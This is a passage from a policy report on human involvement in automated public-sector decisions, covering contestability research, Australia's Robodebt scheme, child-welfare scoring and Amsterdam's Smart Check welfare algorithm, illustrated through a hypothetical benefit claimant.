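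Some replies from the person affected may not need a human listener. Software can recalculate a score from corrected wages, and a current language model can read a letter. A human listener seems more necessary when the person argues that the rule itself would work unfairly in their case. Huq considers machines unfit for decisions with an ethical element and expected them to remain so for the foreseeable future, but he was writing in 2020. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez cite the spread of generative AI as a reason to strengthen a defence of human judgement that does not depend on machines' current limitations.

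### Could a machine show more respect?

Huq also questions the assumption that a human decision-maker respects people more than a machine does. In mass systems such as welfare, an official may judge a claimant in moments. A powerful stranger examines her failings and may dislike her, perhaps out of prejudice. An impersonal system would at least spare her that. He cites Woebot, a therapy chatbot that some users found easier to talk to because they did not feel judged, and suggests that an automated interface might reduce the stigma of claiming benefits. He calls such examples suggestive rather than conclusive.

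He also worries that listening to individuals can make decisions less fair overall. In 2005 the Supreme Court gave federal judges more discretion by ruling that the national sentencing guidelines no longer bound them. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and some studies found wider racial disparities as well.

Huq tests his view on a hard case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she lost federal housing assistance as a result. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq still does not favor a right to human review as the remedy, because he predicts that people with money or education would use it most and that reviewers would struggle to tell honest appeals from dishonest ones. He would rather ask whether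 the system that classified Taylor was flawed, and he proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the tool would have to avoid flawed data and meet the usual industry performance standards.

Defenders of human judgement can reply that dignity depends on how the state treats someone as well as on whether it reaches the right result. Huq himself observes that American law sometimes condemns an official act because of how the state acted. For example, a decision made on racial grounds can be unlawful even if the same decision would be lawful on other grounds. He also admits in a footnote that he may have no complete response to the legal scholar T.R.S. Allan, who links the law's moral claim on citizens' allegiance to their participation in its processes as responsible equals.

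This reply shows that a lower error rate cannot settle the matter, but it does not prove that every human is better than a machine, since a contemptuous official also treats Marta badly. She can have both an accurate model and an official who listens, unless the agency can afford only one of them.

### The appearance of a human

Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, distinguish between a human being in the loop and only appearing to be. They count a person as in the loop only if they have meaningful discretion over particular cases. This is stricter than this report's definition, under which a compulsory rubber stamp still counts. They use the term "skeuomorphic humanity" for cases where a human appears to be involved but lacks this discretion. A skeuomorph is a design feature kept as ornament after losing its function, such as the shutter click on a phone camera.

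One example is a clerk at a motor vehicle office who rejects a driver's digital insurance card because the rules require a paper one. The driver sees a person at the counter and assumes that a good enough argument might work. But the clerk has no power to make an exception and serves only as part of the system's interface.

In the opposite mismatch, which they call "faux automation", a person makes a decision that appears to be automated. If Marta's caseworker told her that "the computer" had stopped her rent money when he could have released it, she would blame the software for a choice that was partly his.

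Brennan-Marquez and colleagues warn that such mismatches risk alienating people and injuring their dignity, and deprive them of a meaningful chance to contest the decision. A false appearance is arguably an injury in itself because it misleads people about their own situation. Even if the decision was correct, someone who wrongly believes that an official has weighed her case may spend her effort trying to persuade him, or give up because she thinks she has already had a hearing.

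They do not condemn every false appearance, and suggest that a care robot's human manner might be worth keeping because it comforts patients. That justification is hard to extend to a benefit refusal, where the false appearance mainly makes the agency's decision look more considered than it was.

Claimants may have no way to check what part a human played in a decision. The GDPR's prohibition on solely automated decisions does not apply when a human is meaningfully involved. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) note in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* that this human can be invisible to the person affected, who has no individual right to be told about them.

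In the preprint *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) objects that research on human oversight usually centres on the professional who uses the system. For Ji, the central question is both whether a caseworker judges well and whether the person affected can still understand, question and reshape the decision. The paper is mostly about life-changing choices such as careers, and it makes this point briefly, without testing it. The point still exposes a gap in the measures of oversight discussed earlier, because a caseworker could override every wrong score and accept every right one while Marta had no idea what was happening to her claim.

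### Thirty seconds and an unread letter

Suppose that Marta applies for a hardship grant from the same agency that put her housing benefit on hold. She attaches a letter explaining that the hold has left her short of money. The agency's software recommends refusal because her average income over the past year was too high, and an official signs the refusal in thirty seconds without opening the letter.

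The official is no safeguard by the standard of individual justice, because he did not read the letter, the one thing in the file that set Marta apart from other applicants with her income. He also fails on the reasons argument, because he cannot be persuaded by a letter he has not read.

Of the three arguments, only role-reversibility could make the official's signature a safeguard, since he might one day need a hardship grant himself. That holds only if it is enough that the person signing could face the same kind of decision. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson value that exposure for what it brings to the act of judgement, but the official made no judgement.

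Huq would not count the signature as protection either, though he might not object to the refusal. He would add that if the rules made last year's income the only test, nothing Marta wrote could have changed the result. Under Brennan-Marquez and colleagues' analysis, the signature may leave her worse off than an openly automated refusal, because it gives the impression that somebody considered what she wrote. Ji's test depends largely on what she can do next, and a signed refusal that does not mention the software gives her little to question.

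### The minimum conditions

To protect a person's dignity, an official must first read the facts of that person's case, including any that the model does not use. For the hardship grant, the official must open the letter and check whether the agency has stopped Marta's rent money. An agency that allows thirty seconds per case makes this impossible, whatever its policy on human involvement.

The official must also hear the person, in writing or in conversation, while her answer can still affect the decision. A form with no space for an explanation does not meet this condition, and neither does a hearing held after she has lost her home. In European data protection law, the idea goes back at least to the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR. Lazcoz and de Hert found in the directive's preparatory work that one reason for human intervention was to let people contest decisions that affect them.

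The official can show mercy only if he is free to depart from the system's output, in practice as well as on paper. Without that freedom, he is in the same position as the clerk at the motor vehicle office. If the law leaves no choice, the agency should say so, because then nobody can protect a person's dignity this way in an individual case, and any complaint should go to whoever wrote the rule.

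Finally, the official must give reasons that respond to what the person said. A list of factors from the model does not answer Marta's letter. Reasons give Marta, her adviser and the reviewer something to check. If the refusal doesn't mention the stopped rent money, they have good grounds to suspect that nobody considered her letter. Reasons cannot guarantee fairness, however, since a prejudiced official can write plausible ones.

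## What do people want from contact with an official?

The arguments for a human decision-maker set out what an official owes someone like Marta, but not what she would ask for if she reached one by telephone. Few researchers have asked the people affected. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) note that most earlier work on contestability was theoretical, and that the few empirical studies had either consulted officials or looked outside the public sector. They interviewed 21 people who had let their homes to tourists and asked what they would do if a city using an algorithm accused them of letting illegally.

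### A warning from the city

The accusation was based on a real proposal that the city of Amsterdam made in November 2019 for a system to help its staff decide which reports of illegal holiday lets to investigate. When somebody reported an address, a model would estimate the probability of an illegal let from data about the residents, the building and earlier housing cases. An official would then decide whether to investigate. The collapse of tourism during the pandemic delayed data collection, and the city had not deployed the system by January 2024.

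The researchers therefore wrote a fictional letter and adapted it to each participant's address and municipality. In it, the municipality said it had found that the participant's home was illegally rented, issued a first warning and threatened a penalty of up to 21,750 euros. Anyone who disagreed could call within six weeks, and staff would ask for more information and let them explain "this violation". With that wording, even the offer of a hearing assumed guilt. The last paragraph disclosed that the department used AI and gave the address of a public register with details of the system.

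Yurrita and colleagues chose seven participants at each of three levels of AI literacy. They first grouped participants by how they rated their own literacy, then adjusted the groups after hearing their answers. Nine participants rented out property in the Netherlands, seven in Spain, and the rest in Portugal, Germany, Canada and the United States. Each interview took about an hour. Participants reacted to the letter first and then read an information sheet about the system, so that the researchers could see whether knowing more changed what people wanted to dispute.

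### Numbers instead of reasons

All the participants wanted above all to know why the system had picked them out. The information sheet contained an answer of sorts. It imitated the output of SHAP, a method that divides a model's result among its inputs, and listed how much each input had raised the risk score. The four largest contributions were these:

| Input | Effect on the risk score |
|---|---:|
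| Street code | +3.87 |
| Whether the person reporting was anonymous | +2.5 |
| Description of the property | +0.95 |
| Floor area | +0.63 |

Participants did not find this very useful. A homeowner cannot move the house to another street, and whether the complainant gave a name has no bearing on whether tourists slept there. One participant asked whether the city was claiming that the home had been let illegally or only that it probably had, and demanded specifics: "Tell me the things I have actually missed."

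The participants had received an explanation but wanted a justification. Suppose the city had written that an advertisement for the home appeared online for two weeks in July and that the owner had not registered the rental. The recipient could then admit or deny this, and could see which rule the city thought applied, which many participants also asked for. If an agency answered a request under Article 86 of the AI Act with a list of weights, that would not help most people reply.

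Almost all of them wanted to spend as little effort as possible on understanding the decision. They asked for something short and clear about their own case, and one suggested putting the detail at the end. They were also willing to talk the decision through with an official, who could translate the jargon.

### Three ways to receive the letter

Participants thought of three situations in which they might get such a letter. In the first, they had broken the rules. They would accept the warning if the city showed its reasons and evidence, and some admitted they might not have known the rules. In the second, they had let the home with a licence and the system had flagged them wrongly, which a copy of the licence should settle. Marta's case is similar, since a payslip with the right date would show what happened, provided somebody tells her the date is the problem.

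In the third case, they had never let the home at all. No document could prove that they had not had tourists, and this was the only case in which some participants began to question the algorithm itself. When nothing a person has done explains an accusation, the obvious explanation is a fault in the method that produced it.

How far they would pursue this depended on how much they knew about AI. Those with low AI literacy were mostly uninterested in how the system worked, because they could not see how they would use the information. Those with medium literacy wanted to ask about the data, including possible bias and breaches of privacy, but doubted that details of the system would help them. Even people who worked with AI were often no more confident. Those who wanted to challenge how the city had built the model and weighted its inputs had experience with AI fairness. The study lists only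 two people who worked on AI fairness, so this last difference is only suggestive.

An agency should therefore be cautious about treating a lack of complaints as evidence that its model works. Most people who receive a wrong decision will try to fix only their own case. Participants thought that challenging the system itself was more realistic if many recipients acted together, because they could compare cases and find recurring errors. A recipient who sees only their own case would struggle to spot these errors, just as Marta's caseworker would with a single file.

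### The reviewer they asked for

Participants generally did not mind if an agency used an algorithm for the first decision, but they generally preferred a human to review an objection. They expected a human to go beyond the frequently asked questions and cope with grey areas, and they thought AI would be unable to change the result. That last reason concerns authority, which an agency could give to software or withhold from a human reviewer. People who ask for a human may want someone with the authority to change the decision, which they assume a human has.

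Many participants wanted the reviewer to listen actively and help find a solution. One contrasted this with a "nameless bureaucrat who doesn't really deal with my issue". Many also thought the reviewer should be an expert in AI, which would be difficult for staff trained in housing or benefits. A few saw the process as a fight, and many wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge to make it more equal.

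Participants broadly agreed that citizens should not have to find the system's mistakes. They valued the right to object, but they thought having to prove their innocence after a false alarm was unfair in itself, and a few wanted compensation for their time. One thought the agency's employees should contest the AI's output before sending any letter. Another proposed that an official contact the person first, explain and discuss the reasons for the flag and, if the alarm was false, stop the system from flagging that person again. At Marta's agency, this would have meant a telephone call before the hold.

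All this takes staff. Yurrita and colleagues warn that automating first decisions may not free enough resources to handle the objections that follow, especially if the model works badly. They write that an agency that cannot give people a proper hearing might have to stop using the system.

The participants were responding to an imagined decision, and a few admitted they would not have read the information sheet in real life. Some of their doubts about the algorithm arose only because they had read it. All of them had at least a bachelor's degree and were used to digital platforms. They also had a home to let, whereas a claimant whose rent money has stopped may care less about what the reviewer knows about AI than about when the money will arrive. The interviews are a good guide to what people might ask for and why, but not to how many would ask for it.

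### Other evidence on the preference for a human

The evidence on perceived fairness is more mixed. Yurrita Semperena's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, which includes the interview study, also reports a crowdsourced experiment. Explanations and a chance to appeal made the process seem fairer, but she found no evidence that human oversight did. A later study, which combined interviews with a large quantitative survey, found that human intervention had a positive effect. People's judgements of it depended on who the decision-maker was, what type of model the organisation used and where the data came from.

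One possible reason for the difference is that an appeal gives the person affected a way to act, whereas oversight alone gives them no way to reach the official who supervises the system. Yurrita Semperena concludes that human intervention should mean more than an official making the final decision.

*Exploring citizens' stances on AI in public services* (Schmager and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 20 people in Norway who were shown a prototype of an AI-supported welfare service. The participants were generally positive, which the researchers attributed partly to high trust in government and partly to the reassurance of having humans in the loop and being able to see how the system used data. Some of the holiday landlords were similarly trusting, and assumed that a public body would have made sure its data was good. Such trust helps a careful agency, but it also helps a careless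 one, at least until people try to get a mistake corrected.

### Robodebt's missing telephone number

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an agency automates accusations and makes its staff hard to reach. Glenn (2017) examined the scheme in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* as acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about federal agencies. From July 2016, the Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits service Centrelink, did the scheme's income matching through an online system. If the tax data differed from what a person had reported, the system sent a letter asking them to confirm or correct the figures online within 21 days. If they did not respond, or left gaps, the system spread the income evenly over the period of employment and used the result to calculate a debt.

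Averaging works badly for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, loses her job, and truthfully reports no income while she claims benefits for the second half. If her employer's record covers the entire year, the system divides her $13,000 in earnings by 26 and calculates an income of $500 in every fortnight. Because that includes the 13 fortnights in which she earned nothing, she appears to owe money.

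Before the change, staff investigated about 20,000 of the highest-risk discrepancies a year and could use legal powers to get records from employers. The department expected about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17. It saved effort largely by no longer using those powers, so recipients had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left six years earlier. The department's website had at first advised people to keep employment records for only six months. The holiday landlords said they should not have to gather evidence, and under Robodebt this work fell to people with far less money and time.

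Recipients also struggled to reach anyone who understood the system. Glenn found that letters sent before 20 January 2017 did not include the number of the department's compliance helpline, which had trained staff, or mention that an officer could help. The number was also hard to find in the online system. People rang Centrelink's general lines instead and waited longer.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, also heard evidence about the letters. The Canberra Times' *Robodebt rolled out despite pilot problems*, a report of one of its hearings, states that the letters at first gave no telephone number and told people to raise issues on the website. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the letters had no contact numbers for certain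 periods. Glenn's narrower finding concerns only the helpline. By all three accounts, recipients could not learn from an early letter how to reach the staff who knew how the debt had arisen.

When recipients did not respond, the system averaged their income, which could leave them with a debt. At the hearing, Holmes put to a witness the "cynical view" that a pilot had shown more than half of recipients would not respond, and that the department went ahead because it could then raise the debts. The witness denied that this was the aim and said the department had wanted people to engage. Whatever the intention, the lack of a telephone number made it harder for people to respond, and the system penalised those who did not.

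Glenn describes several people whose debts shrank once somebody looked at fuller information.

| Complainant | First debt | After reassessment | What had gone wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Ms D | $2,203.24 | $332.21 | She had payslips but could not work out how to enter her fortnightly pay |
| Mr S | $3,777.43 | $0 | He confirmed a correct annual total, not knowing that the system would average it |
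| Ms H | $5,874.53 | $0 | The system spread her pay over a year, although she had left the job in November |
| Ms G | $2,914.20 | $610.07 | The letters went to an online account that she had set up only for Medicare |
| Ms B | $1,441.64 | $267.51 | The letters went to her parents' address, where she no longer lived |

He chose these cases to illustrate complaints, so they do not show how common such errors were. The department could not have said how common they were either, because it had not modelled how many debts would be too high or too low.

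Later findings cast doubt on other parts of his report. He was satisfied that the debts were accurate on the information the department had at the time. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024), the Royal Commission later found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules of the Social Security Act. It is also unclear how independent the 2017 report was. InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022) describes evidence that department officials tried to influence it, including an email that called the Ombudsman's request for feedback "a great opportunity to effectively co-write the report". His criticism of the letters is easier to trust, because the department had reason to play it down and had already added the missing number.

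A follow-up by the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) found significant progress on Glenn's eight recommendations, all of which the department had accepted. Better letters and a better-staffed helpline could help a person enter her payslips, but averaging would still be unlawful.

### Being heard and having influence

Many of the people who complained to Glenn had spoken to an official, often several times. Mr R rang in January 2017. By his account, the official who answered recognised the problem with his employers' names but told him to verify the details online, which he did not know how to do. If he went to a Centrelink office, staff would direct him to a computer and leave him to use it alone. Mr J spent 47 minutes on a call about a debt of $92.28. The official told him that the calculation seemed to contain an error and that he did not need to do anything more. Two days later he received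 a letter asking him to pay.

Ms H gave officials more information than the others did, but it had the least effect. She told the department that she had left her job, and sent bank statements and an employment contract. An officer still decided that she had worked there all year. When she rang, staff sent her back to the website. Another officer later told her that nothing could be done without payslips and a certificate from her former employer. When Ms H asked whether the department could contact the employer itself, the officer said that this was Ms H's responsibility. Centrelink's files showed that it had already contacted the employer in December 2010, and that the employer had confirmed her departure.

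People are heard when an official takes in what they say, and they have influence when what they say can change the result. Mr J's official listened for most of an hour and even agreed with him, but the demand for payment still went out. A courteous official who cannot change the result or pass the case to someone who can gives people a chance to be heard but no influence.

People can value a hearing even when it cannot change the decision. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students who could give their views on a work target thought the procedure fairer than students who could not, even when they spoke after the experimenter had fixed the target. Those who spoke before the decision thought it fairer still. The experiment supports treating people politely, but it also shows a problem with relying on satisfaction surveys, because an agency could make people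 feel better treated without correcting a single wrong decision.

People can also have influence over a decision without knowing it. The department told Glenn that if Mr S had entered his pay by fortnight, the system would have used those figures. But nobody had explained to Mr S that confirming the annual total would set off the averaging. Someone who knew the system could have told him in a few minutes which figures mattered. For people in his position, contact is useful because it lets them find out what information would change the decision while they still have time to supply it.

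The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended several changes that would make officials easier to reach, including contact by telephone and in person as well as online, more face-to-face help for vulnerable people, and a clear path to review of automated decisions. Other recommendations would give that contact more effect. Staff should not pursue a debt while the person is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows it, and managers should have a way to respond when front-line staff report problems. The Australian Government's *Government Response* lists putting humans back at the centre of public services among ministers' aims. Mr R had already reached a human, so that alone would not have helped him.

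If Marta rings the benefits agency, she will explain that her wages arrived late and wait to hear what happens next. The person who answers might be able to correct the record and release her rent money, or send the file to a colleague who can and tell her when to expect an answer. If he can do neither, he should say so at the start of the call so that she can focus on her written objection.

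## Can an official also be an advocate for the person affected?

The official who takes Marta's call and corrects her record has listened to her and used his authority. An advocate would go further, perhaps by telling her which payslip will persuade the reviewer or ringing the bakery for it himself. In Lipsky's account, street-level bureaucrats act as advocates when they use their knowledge and position to get clients the best treatment the limits of the service allow. The training and professional codes of social workers, teachers, doctors and lawyers make advocacy an explicit duty.

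Lipsky also thought the rest of an official's job works against advocacy. Advocacy takes time, which leaves less for other clients. The agency holds on to its resources and tries to treat everyone alike, while an advocate looks for loopholes that will help one person. An official must also judge whether clients are telling the truth, which is hard while taking their side. And officials often have to present clients to people whose trust they need to keep. Employment counsellors, for example, recommend only their best candidates so that employers will keep trusting their recommendations.

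He was suspicious of officials who tell clients that nothing can be done. Often the agency could change its priorities for the client but does not intend to. An official who knows whether the agency is unable or unwilling to help, and tells the client which, is already doing part of an advocate's work.

### When the decision starts with a score

An official without a scoring model can often help a client by deciding a doubtful point in her favour. When a model scores the case, he has to influence its inputs or contest the score. Marta's caseworker could add a note that her wages arrived late, which would give the reviewer context the model lacked. He could move the late payment to the month she earned it, knowing that her score would fall. Or he could ask his supervisor for permission to disregard the score, as hotline workers in Allegheny County sometimes have to do.

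Moving the payment to the correct date is honest. But a caseworker who knows which entries lower a score can also use that knowledge to change a record that is already correct.

Caseworkers acted as advocates at a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) studied the agency for eight months in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, attending 55 meetings and conducting 20 interviews. State rules required the agency to use an algorithm called CANS. Its main purpose was to score a foster child's mental health needs, based on the child's behaviour over the past 30 days, and recommend a suitable level of foster home. The state then began also using the scores to set foster parents' pay, with higher rates for children with greater needs.

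When foster parents thought the rate was too low, caseworkers raised the child's scores until the algorithm produced a higher one. They had a good reason, because children suffer when a foster placement breaks down. The formula could also reduce foster parents' pay after they helped a child recover, because caseworkers repeated the assessment every six months.

This also harmed the child. Staff told the researchers that the assessment had become "all about the rate", with little attention to the child's mental health. Caseworkers were supposed to interview teachers and other people who knew the child, but because of high caseloads they spoke only to the foster parents, who had a financial reason to exaggerate. New caseworkers learned from colleagues how to manipulate the scores. Presumably the inflated scores also made it harder for the state to see that its pay formula was at fault, since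 each caseworker had quietly worked around it.

It is also unclear whom these caseworkers were advocating for. A higher rate helped the foster parents directly, but it helped the child only if it kept the placement going. One supervisor said that foster parents' demands pressured case managers and supervisors to score children higher, which sounds more like giving in to the foster parents than taking the child's side.

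In *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, a two-year ethnography, Saxena and Guha (2023) use "repair work" to mean the extra labour caseworkers take on when an algorithm disrupts their decisions or the agency's procedures. Caseworkers do this on top of their ordinary work, without extra time or money.

The agency in the 2021 study also had a tool, the Seven Essential Ingredients, that let staff take a family's side more openly. A team filled it in together, discussing the child's trauma, relationships and carers, and spent longest on whatever mattered most in that case. Caseworkers used it to plan help for families and to prepare them to win a favourable decision in court. The agency's leaders refused to reduce the results to a single number because they expected staff would manipulate it.

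### What accompaniment involves

Outside helpers face different obstacles. *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 44 people about what happens when the authorities refuse or ignore someone's application for housing or land.

| | Boston area, United States | Near Chennai, India |
|---|---|---|
| What people applied for | Public housing, rent vouchers and priority status | A *patta*, the free land deed a family needs before it can build |
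| Applicants | 6 | 20 |
| Outside helpers | 2 case managers, 3 lawyers | 2 NGO coordinators, 1 lawyer |
| Officials | 4 | 6 |

The Indian applicants were Irula, an Indigenous community with a long history of landlessness. None of the public agencies used an algorithm for these decisions. The researchers chose housing and land because governments and the World Bank are developing algorithms for housing services, and they wanted to understand the existing inequalities that such tools would carry over.

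They describe the helpers' work as "accompaniment", a term from the physician and anthropologist Paul Farmer. He used it for medical care that continues for as long as the patient needs it and includes solidarity and practical help, such as money. The helper has to learn from the person being helped, who also decides when the task is finished. Accompaniment is broader than a lawyer's advocacy at a hearing and can start years earlier, for example when the person is missing an identity document.

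Near Chennai, the coordinators, who were Irula themselves, began by going from house to house to find out which papers each family lacked. They put the applications together, because each trip to a government office meant lost wages. In the Boston area, one case manager noticed that housing staff were asking her client for information that state regulations did not require. Catching such a request can keep an undocumented immigrant from being refused.

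Somebody had to follow up on each application after it was submitted. Indian officials sometimes demanded bribes or claimed that an application had never arrived. The coordinators kept dated copies and asked officials to sign them at every follow-up meeting. If an official still did not respond, the coordinators could make a formal request for information or take the application to the head of the district, whose instructions junior officials found harder to ignore. A woman in the Boston area had no such help. She checked on her own application for about a decade, then discovered that the housing authority had taken her off the list, and staff told her to reapply.

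After a refusal or a threat to end someone's benefits, lawyers described the person's troubles in terms the authority would accept. One lawyer said that tenants without a lawyer tend to apologise and promise it won't happen again. He would instead explain that the client was in treatment for anxiety and depression, and that a doctor would be asked about changing the medication. Another lawyer pointed out that agencies are not supposed to require "magic language", such as "reasonable accommodation", but may offer no help to people who do not use it.

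Sometimes the helpers brought together people with the same problem. A woman near Chennai could not get a widow's card because her husband had disappeared and she had no death certificate. The district head had repeatedly refused her and others in the same position. They went to his office as a group, attracted media attention, and got their cards right away.

### Why explaining a refusal is not enough

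The housing authority refused priority status to one applicant, an immigrant from El Salvador. She was reluctant to appeal because she did not want "to stir up trouble". Her case manager, who understood why the authority had refused her, guided her through the appeal, and it succeeded. She told the researchers afterwards that she still did not understand the refusal, and said she would not appeal again.

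Other people might fully understand a refusal and still be unable to challenge it. Residents of one Indian village said their council leader had moved them down the list for government housing because they had not supported him in an election. Many women there were afraid to meet officials alone. In the Boston area, people often did not know they had a legal defence, and they would not have learned of it from an explanation of the refusal.

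Karusala and colleagues therefore conclude that explanations are necessary but insufficient. They are especially doubtful about counterfactual explanations, which describe what change in a person's data would have led to a different result. This approach treats the decision as correct and leaves the applicant to change. Marta might learn that steadier wages would have lowered her score, but that is little use to her because she works irregular shifts. The researchers suggest that explanations also include common defences and the kinds of context that have helped other people's appeals.

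The study may overstate how much helpers achieve. The NGO arranged many of the meetings in India, and one of its workers translated from Tamil. The researchers also found some of the American applicants through lawyers and case managers. People who had managed alone, or whose helper had let them down, were less likely to take part. The study also does not compare success rates with and without help. Its evidence on the obstacles people face is much stronger.

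### Inside and outside advocates

A housing official in the Boston area described small ways she took applicants' side. If someone's address was a homeless shelter, where people do not check their post regularly, she waited a couple of days before sending a refusal. If she knew an applicant did not speak English, she added a translation from Google Translate. A lawyer could not have done either, because the lawyer would not have seen the letter before it went out.

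Marta's caseworker has the same advantage. He can open her wage record and release the payment today, while the charity adviser has to ask for documents after the money has stopped, and may never learn that the agency used a model.

But the caseworker also depends on the agency for his job. Community Care, a British trade publication for social care staff, warns that professionals who advocate for clients in housing and social services run a high risk of conflict with their employer. It reports little such risk in social security cases, probably because a different body pays the benefit. Marta's caseworker works for the body that pays, so he would be arguing against his own employer.

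An outside advocate, such as the independent third party that many of the holiday landlords wanted, can also make threats. After an Indian village council leader ignored repeated requests for utilities, the NGO's lawyer raised the possibility of going to court, and the leader immediately had a water connection installed.

Independent advocates are of little use to people who cannot find them. Housing authorities in the Boston area sent details of legal services with their refusals, but many applicants still did not know whom to call. Legal organisations there were short of resources and concentrated on people about to lose a home, which left less help for people whose applications had been refused. Outside advocates are also not completely independent. The Indian coordinators learned how the system worked by building relationships with officials, which they then had reason to protect.

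Outside advocates have even less information to work with when an algorithm is involved. One lawyer in the Karusala study was building a case against a screening tool used by private landlords, which seemed to reject tenants, including people with rent vouchers, without good reason. The lawyer worked with housing NGOs to find people the tool had rejected, help them deal with the rejection, and test which applications got through. *Contestability on the Margins*, a summary of the study by Harvard's CRCS research centre, proposes that agencies consult intermediaries when designing such tools and make sure they understand how the tools work. It also suggests asking applicants whether they would like an advocate to contact them, since many will not call a number on a letter.

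### Amsterdam's Participation Council

Advocates can also object to a system before it affects anybody. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, describes how Amsterdam's Participation Council tried to do this when the city planned an algorithm called Smart Check. The council is a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients, advocates and other outside representatives.

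Smart Check would score welfare applications and pick out those most likely to contain major errors. The city hoped it would eventually replace the caseworkers who decided which applications to send for investigation. Developers trained it on about 3,400 past investigations and chose a type of model whose predictions people can interpret.

City employees first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, and two more meetings followed. The council's criticism led the city to drop some variables, including ones that could introduce bias, such as age, but council members still objected to the whole idea. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

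The city continued without the council's support. Tests in May 2022 showed that the model wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. Developers corrected this by changing the weight of different cases in the training data, and the city began a pilot with real applications in 2023. Over nearly 1,600 applications, the model flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the cases that deserved investigation. It was biased again, this time against women and Dutch nationals, although the developers had left gender and nationality out of the model. The city's head of social affairs ended the pilot in November 2023.

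The council had correctly warned that the system might discriminate, but it deserves little credit for the city's decision to stop, which was based on the pilot's results. The council influenced the model's variables but had almost no influence on whether the model should exist. openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen panel*, a page on the city's research platform, calls the council's contribution "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use. That description is generous, since the city rejected the main point of the council's advice.

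Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed. He thought its members were too emotional about the benefits system and afraid of another scandal. He may be right that they would always have refused, but an advisory body that always approves would be no use either. A fairer criticism is that stopping Smart Check did not make the old process fair. The city's own analysis had found that caseworkers, too, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, replied that the council had always called the existing system discriminatory.

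She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, heavy paperwork and its distrust of claimants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who had advised the city informally, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to assistance but had not applied. Krzysztof Gajos, one of Karusala's co-authors, makes a similar suggestion in a news article from Harvard's engineering school.

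### Does advocacy favour the articulate?

An official who takes people's side has to choose whose, and may well choose those who are pleasant, fluent or similar to himself. Lipsky describes Boston housing officials who coached elderly applicants on how to qualify for emergency housing. Those applicants got better homes sooner, and others who deserved them just as much lost out. The officials could still feel they were being fair, because they had bent no rules and had only chosen whom to tell.

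The housing official who delayed her letters was kind, but she could send a translation only when she happened to know that the recipient did not speak English, so a stranger who needed one got a letter in English.

This objection is most serious when the supply of something is fixed. If an official's coaching gets one family an empty flat, another family does not get it. Marta's housing benefit is different, because correcting her wage record takes nothing from other claimants except the caseworker's time. It would still be unfair to correct her record and leave the same mistake in someone else's.

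One reply is to require officials to give everyone the help that some now give as a favour. Karusala and colleagues describe housing authorities that must write to applicants before refusing them because of a criminal record, which gives them a chance to explain. They propose that agencies publish the exceptions they are willing to make and offer deadline extensions without being asked. An algorithm could request more information when a case is close to the threshold for approval. Hearing officers could help people without lawyers bring out facts that support a legal defence. If Boston's housing officials had given every applicant the same coaching, elderly applicants would have lost their unfair advantage, but the number of flats would not have increased.

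Such duties can easily become formalities. A deputy director at one housing authority said that few people answered the letters sent before a refusal, and wondered whether they had received them. A telephone call might work better, but Marta's caseworker handles 41 claims a day. Spending five minutes on a call about each one would take him almost three and a half hours, so the agency would have to give him fewer claims.

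A duty owed to every claimant also does not cover everything an advocate does. The agency can require the caseworker to ring every claimant before he stops a payment, and to tell them which documents would help. It is much less likely to require him to argue that its threshold of 70 is too low, or that uneven wages should not count against people who work shifts. Marta would need someone from outside the agency to make those arguments.

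## Who is answerable when a joint decision is wrong?

Marta's objection succeeds, and the reviewer releases her rent money. By then she owes her landlord a late fee. She wants to know who is answerable for the mistake, but the only name she has is the caseworker's, from the bottom of the letter.

People use "accountable" in at least three senses. An accountable person may have to explain a decision, have the power to correct it, or bear the penalty if it was wrong. The owner of a small shop usually has all three roles, but in Marta's agency they are separated. She will ask the caseworker for an explanation, but he can offer little. If her story reaches a newspaper, his manager may reprimand him. He could have released her payment, but he cannot change the data, the model or the threshold behind the hold.

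The agency could easily leave the official with even less power, for instance by requiring a manager's approval for every release. He would then have to explain a hold, and take the blame for it, without being able to lift it. The agency can name him as the decision-maker by adding one line to its procedures, but giving him real power takes time and money.

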